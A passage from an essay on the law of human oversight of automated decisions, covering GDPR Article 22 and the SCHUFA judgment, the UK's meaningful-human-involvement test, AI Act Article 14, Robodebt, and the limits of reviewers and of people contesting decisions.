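The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

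In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for a lender to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign each refusal. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

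The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application. The CJEU held that a score with such a determining role is itself a decision under Article 22, even though another company decides whether to lend. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score to OQ, and the bank generally couldn't have explained it properly because it wouldn't have known how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

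The judgment leaves some doubt about how much influence a score must have to count as a decision. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 low scorers clearly draws strongly on the score, but the court didn't say whether refusing 60 would be enough. SCHUFA doesn't control what its customers do with its scores, so the same score might count as a decision at one bank and only as information at another. A high rate of agreement with the score doesn't prove that the clerks are careless, since they may have checked the files and found that the score was usually right.

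In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. The change would become law only if the European Parliament and the member states adopted it.

### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament has since replaced its Article 22. The British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026) brought the change into force on 5 February 2026 for decisions made from that day on.

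British organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. The parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), use the same test but count a decision as significant only if it is adverse to the person.

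Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that set whether human involvement in a type of case counts as meaningful. This could settle hard cases quickly, but it could also let a government count a glance at a screen as meaningful involvement.

For now, the most detailed account of the test is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. For human involvement to be meaningful, a person should:

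- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should check each person's case before the decision takes effect. Spot checks don't count, because they leave some cases unchecked. These criteria cover most of what an operator needs to stop a mistaken strike, although the regulator doesn't say how long a reviewer should spend on each file or how many mistakes she should catch.

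The guidance was a draft, open for consultation until 29 May 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, and was still a draft in August. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) notes that courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, so it will have more force than ordinary guidance.

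Hiring practice can fall far short of the test. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers the regulator contacted thought their software only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and picked candidates by hand. In one case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator counts those rejections as solely automated, even though she clicks the button each time.

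An employer may have a person assess the successful applicant for a job but reject others on an automated score alone, even though rejected applicants have more need of human judgement. Employers are tempted to do this when they receive many applications. In a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37% reported fully automated rejections.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks for

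The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most software for credit scoring, recruitment, public benefits and border control. Under Article 14, developers must build such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
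- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The first three abilities help a person notice and judge an error, and the other two let her act on that judgement. Article 14 is therefore better than merely requiring a human to be present. Awareness of automation bias is probably its weakest item, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors. A separate article requires organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a rate at which overseers must catch errors.

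A stop button can be too broad for automated decisions about people, as it can in missile defence. If a clerk responds to one wrong refusal by halting the software that pays benefits, thousands of people may have no money for rent. She usually needs the power to override a single result instead.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If EU or national lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate, they can exempt police, migration and border authorities, which weakens the rule where a false match can do a lot of harm.

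The EU had planned to start most of these high-risk duties in August 2026 but postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for uses such as credit scoring, hiring and border control now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

### The clerk and the person who sets the threshold

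The clerk at the lender can correct one refusal at a time, but her manager can change many decisions at once by changing the system. If he lowers the threshold from 600 to 580 and 600 applicants have scores in between, he turns those refusals into loans in an afternoon. If he fixes the fault that mixes up people's debts and this removes 200 of the 300 mistakes, the clerk has 100 left to find. She still catches half, so 50 people wrongly go without a loan instead of 150.

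This suggests that the law may mostly give a reviewer preventive control over single cases and leave productive control to whoever chooses the data, the threshold and the purpose. The table sorts the main duties by who holds the control they create.

| Rule | What it requires | Who holds the control | Main kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated decision outside the exceptions | Someone who takes part in the decision | Shared |
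| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention on request | A reviewer, over one case | Preventive |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A chance to contest the decision | The affected person, over her own case | Preventive |
| GDPR, recital 71 | Sound statistics and few errors | Whoever produces the score | Productive |
| GDPR, Article 5 | No use of data for incompatible purposes | The organisation | Intentional order |
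| UK test | Meaningful involvement, or else safeguards | A reviewer, over one case | Preventive and shared |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Understanding, awareness of bias, interpretation | The overseer | Supports preventive |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Power to override | The overseer, over one case | Preventive |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Power to stop | The overseer, over the whole system | Preventive |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Suitable data and adequate accuracy | The developer | Productive |

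The hypothesis fits the duties about human oversight well, but it is too strong as a claim about the laws as a whole, because they also regulate data, accuracy and purpose. The SCHUFA judgment also extends Article 22 to the company that produces the score. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that the regulator's expectations in hiring include regular testing and monthly reviews for bias. These are useful mainly to people who can change the system.

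The hypothesis may also understate the reviewer's control. If the clerk can grant a loan on her own judgement, she has productive control over that loan as well as the power to block a refusal. She differs from her manager mainly in how many outcomes she can change.

British guidance on advance decisions differs from Wood, who holds that limits set before launch can amount to meaningful control of a weapon. The ICO holds that designing or building a system is not meaningful involvement, because designers finish long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. Yet the employers it studied had often set the weights that determined the scores, so they strongly influenced who got an interview. The ICO does accept that people can make simple decisions in advance. When a shop decides which payment cards to accept and a machine rejects the others, the shop has made the decision. But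 when a system evaluates a person, human involvement is meaningful only if someone looks at that person's case.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows what a reviewer can miss when the rule itself is wrong. Between 2015 and 2019, the government looked for overpaid benefits by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned 1,300 dollars a fortnight for half the year and lived on benefits for the rest. Averaging would credit her with 650 dollars every fortnight, including those when she truthfully reported no income, and so create a debt. A clerk who checked the division would find it correct. A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. Overturning individual debts would have helped the people charged, but fixing the scheme required an end to averaging, which was up to ministers and senior officials.

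### The officer who could not explain

When an algorithm flagged the architect Eyal Weizman, the reviewer had mostly nominal control over even a single decision. Weizman leads Forensic Architecture, a London research group that investigates human rights violations. By his account, he was preparing to fly to Miami for an exhibition in February 2020 when the American authorities revoked his visa waiver. The officer at the embassy in London didn't know what had triggered the algorithm, but suggested that it might be someone Weizman had met, somewhere he had been, or a pattern in his contacts and travel. The officer asked for fifteen years of travel history and the names of people who might have triggered it. Weizman declined to give the names.

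The officer had time, and presumably some say in whether Weizman got a visa, but the system gave him no reason for the flag that he could examine. If it had flagged a particular phone number, he could have asked whose it was. Instead, he could only collect more data and hope it would explain the flag. He had no meaningful preventive control because he couldn't judge whether the flag was a mistake, and neither a stop button nor more time would have changed that.

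It is harder to say whether productive control was also missing. The system may have done exactly what its owners wanted by flagging anyone with a certain pattern of contacts. But an investigator of state violence may well meet the same people as a suspect, for different reasons. A system that can't distinguish investigators from suspects fails the tracking condition, even if it never misreads its data. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened here, since the authorities haven't published the reason for the flag, and they may have had a good one that they kept from the officer.

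Shared control had also broken down. The people who built or configured the system may have understood it, and the officer dealt with its consequences, but they shared no useful information. A British officer who reviewed a case this way would fail at least two of the regulator's draft criteria, because he would understand neither the system's logic nor the factors behind its output. Article 14 of the AI Act would require a European border system to let the officer interpret the flag. Neither standard would necessarily apply to a security service, since Britain has separate data rules for its intelligence services and the AI Act exempts systems used only for national security.

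### Whether oversight makes bad systems acceptable

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies give false reassurance. Agencies can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm on the grounds that a human will check it, and when it goes wrong, they and the software company can blame the human.

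Suppose the lender's loan officers, working without any score, wrongly refused 100 people a year. Using the score alone would raise that to 300, and the board would reject the software. The clerk corrects half of those mistakes, which leaves 150. If her presence persuades the board to buy the software, 50 more people a year will be wrongly refused a loan than when the loan officers decided.

Green wants agencies to show first that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, rather than simply drop human review. The public should be able to examine this justification, and a democratic body should approve it before the agency uses the system. This puts the burden of justification on people with productive control.

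The best reply to Green is that his argument depends on what would happen without the duty. If the lender would use the score anyway, removing the clerk raises the number of wrongful refusals from 150 to 300. Many agencies already use such systems, and courts can't wait for each one to be justified. Even a badly performed review leaves records that may expose a bad system. But the reply only supports keeping the clerk, not assuming that she catches every mistake, so the board should measure how many she catches and compare the result with the old 100.

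Green's worry is especially serious when a reviewer's presence removes other protections. In Britain, meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the automated-decision rules, so the person loses the special rights to an explanation and to contest the result, though other data protection rights remain. The regulator, the ICO, says employers can either involve a person properly in every decision or automate and provide the safeguards. But even a careful reviewer makes mistakes, and the applicant may be the only one who can spot them. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement human involvement inconsistently, so some may withhold safeguards that the law requires. Article 86 of the AI Act deals better with this loss of protection, because its right to an explanation also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk system's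 output.

### When the affected person objects

A person who is refused a loan can object to the decision, unlike the passengers in the minibus, who could not object to the strike. Being able to object gives her a form of preventive control from outside the system. She often has information that no reviewer has. For example, the clerk may see an unpaid debt of 4,000 euros in her file that she knows belongs to a cousin with the same name.

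A person who objects to an automated decision has less control than an operator who can abort a drone strike, because the objection only obliges someone else to reconsider. It also usually comes after the decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision takes effect, from human intervention, which a person can request afterwards. A British organisation must act on such a request within a month, or within three if the case is complex, and by then a flat may have gone to another tenant or a flight may have left.

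An objection succeeds only if the person knows they can object, sees what went wrong, writes in and convinces the lender. Suppose that 120 of the 150 people whom the clerk missed learn that they can object, and 60 of those can tell from the explanation what went wrong. If 20 of them write in and the lender agrees with 16, about one in nine of the original 150 get their loan. If a clearer explanation helped 108 of the 120 see the mistake, and the same proportions wrote in and succeeded, about 29 would get their loan.

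The ICO wants the explanation to cover the particular decision, including the factors that contributed to it and any data from another company, and not just repeat a general privacy notice. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two interests. The ruling would have helped OQ, to whom SCHUFA had refused to disclose its weights, but not Weizman, who was dealing with the American authorities and could hardly contest a pattern that nobody would describe to him.

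Letting people contest decisions also reveals only some of the errors. People who got a loan by mistake don't complain, so objections bring wrongful refusals to light but not wrongful approvals. The ICO notes that people in financial difficulty, people with certain disabilities and children may be less able to understand or challenge a decision. A welfare office could therefore receive few complaints because its software mostly harms people who can't easily complain.

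Objections can still help people who never objected, if someone with productive control examines the results. The ICO recommends that organisations monitor how often reviewers change decisions after a challenge, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. At the lender, 16 of the 20 objections succeeded, so the manager should search the other refusals for the same mistake, even though 16 corrections is a small number among 10,000 applications.
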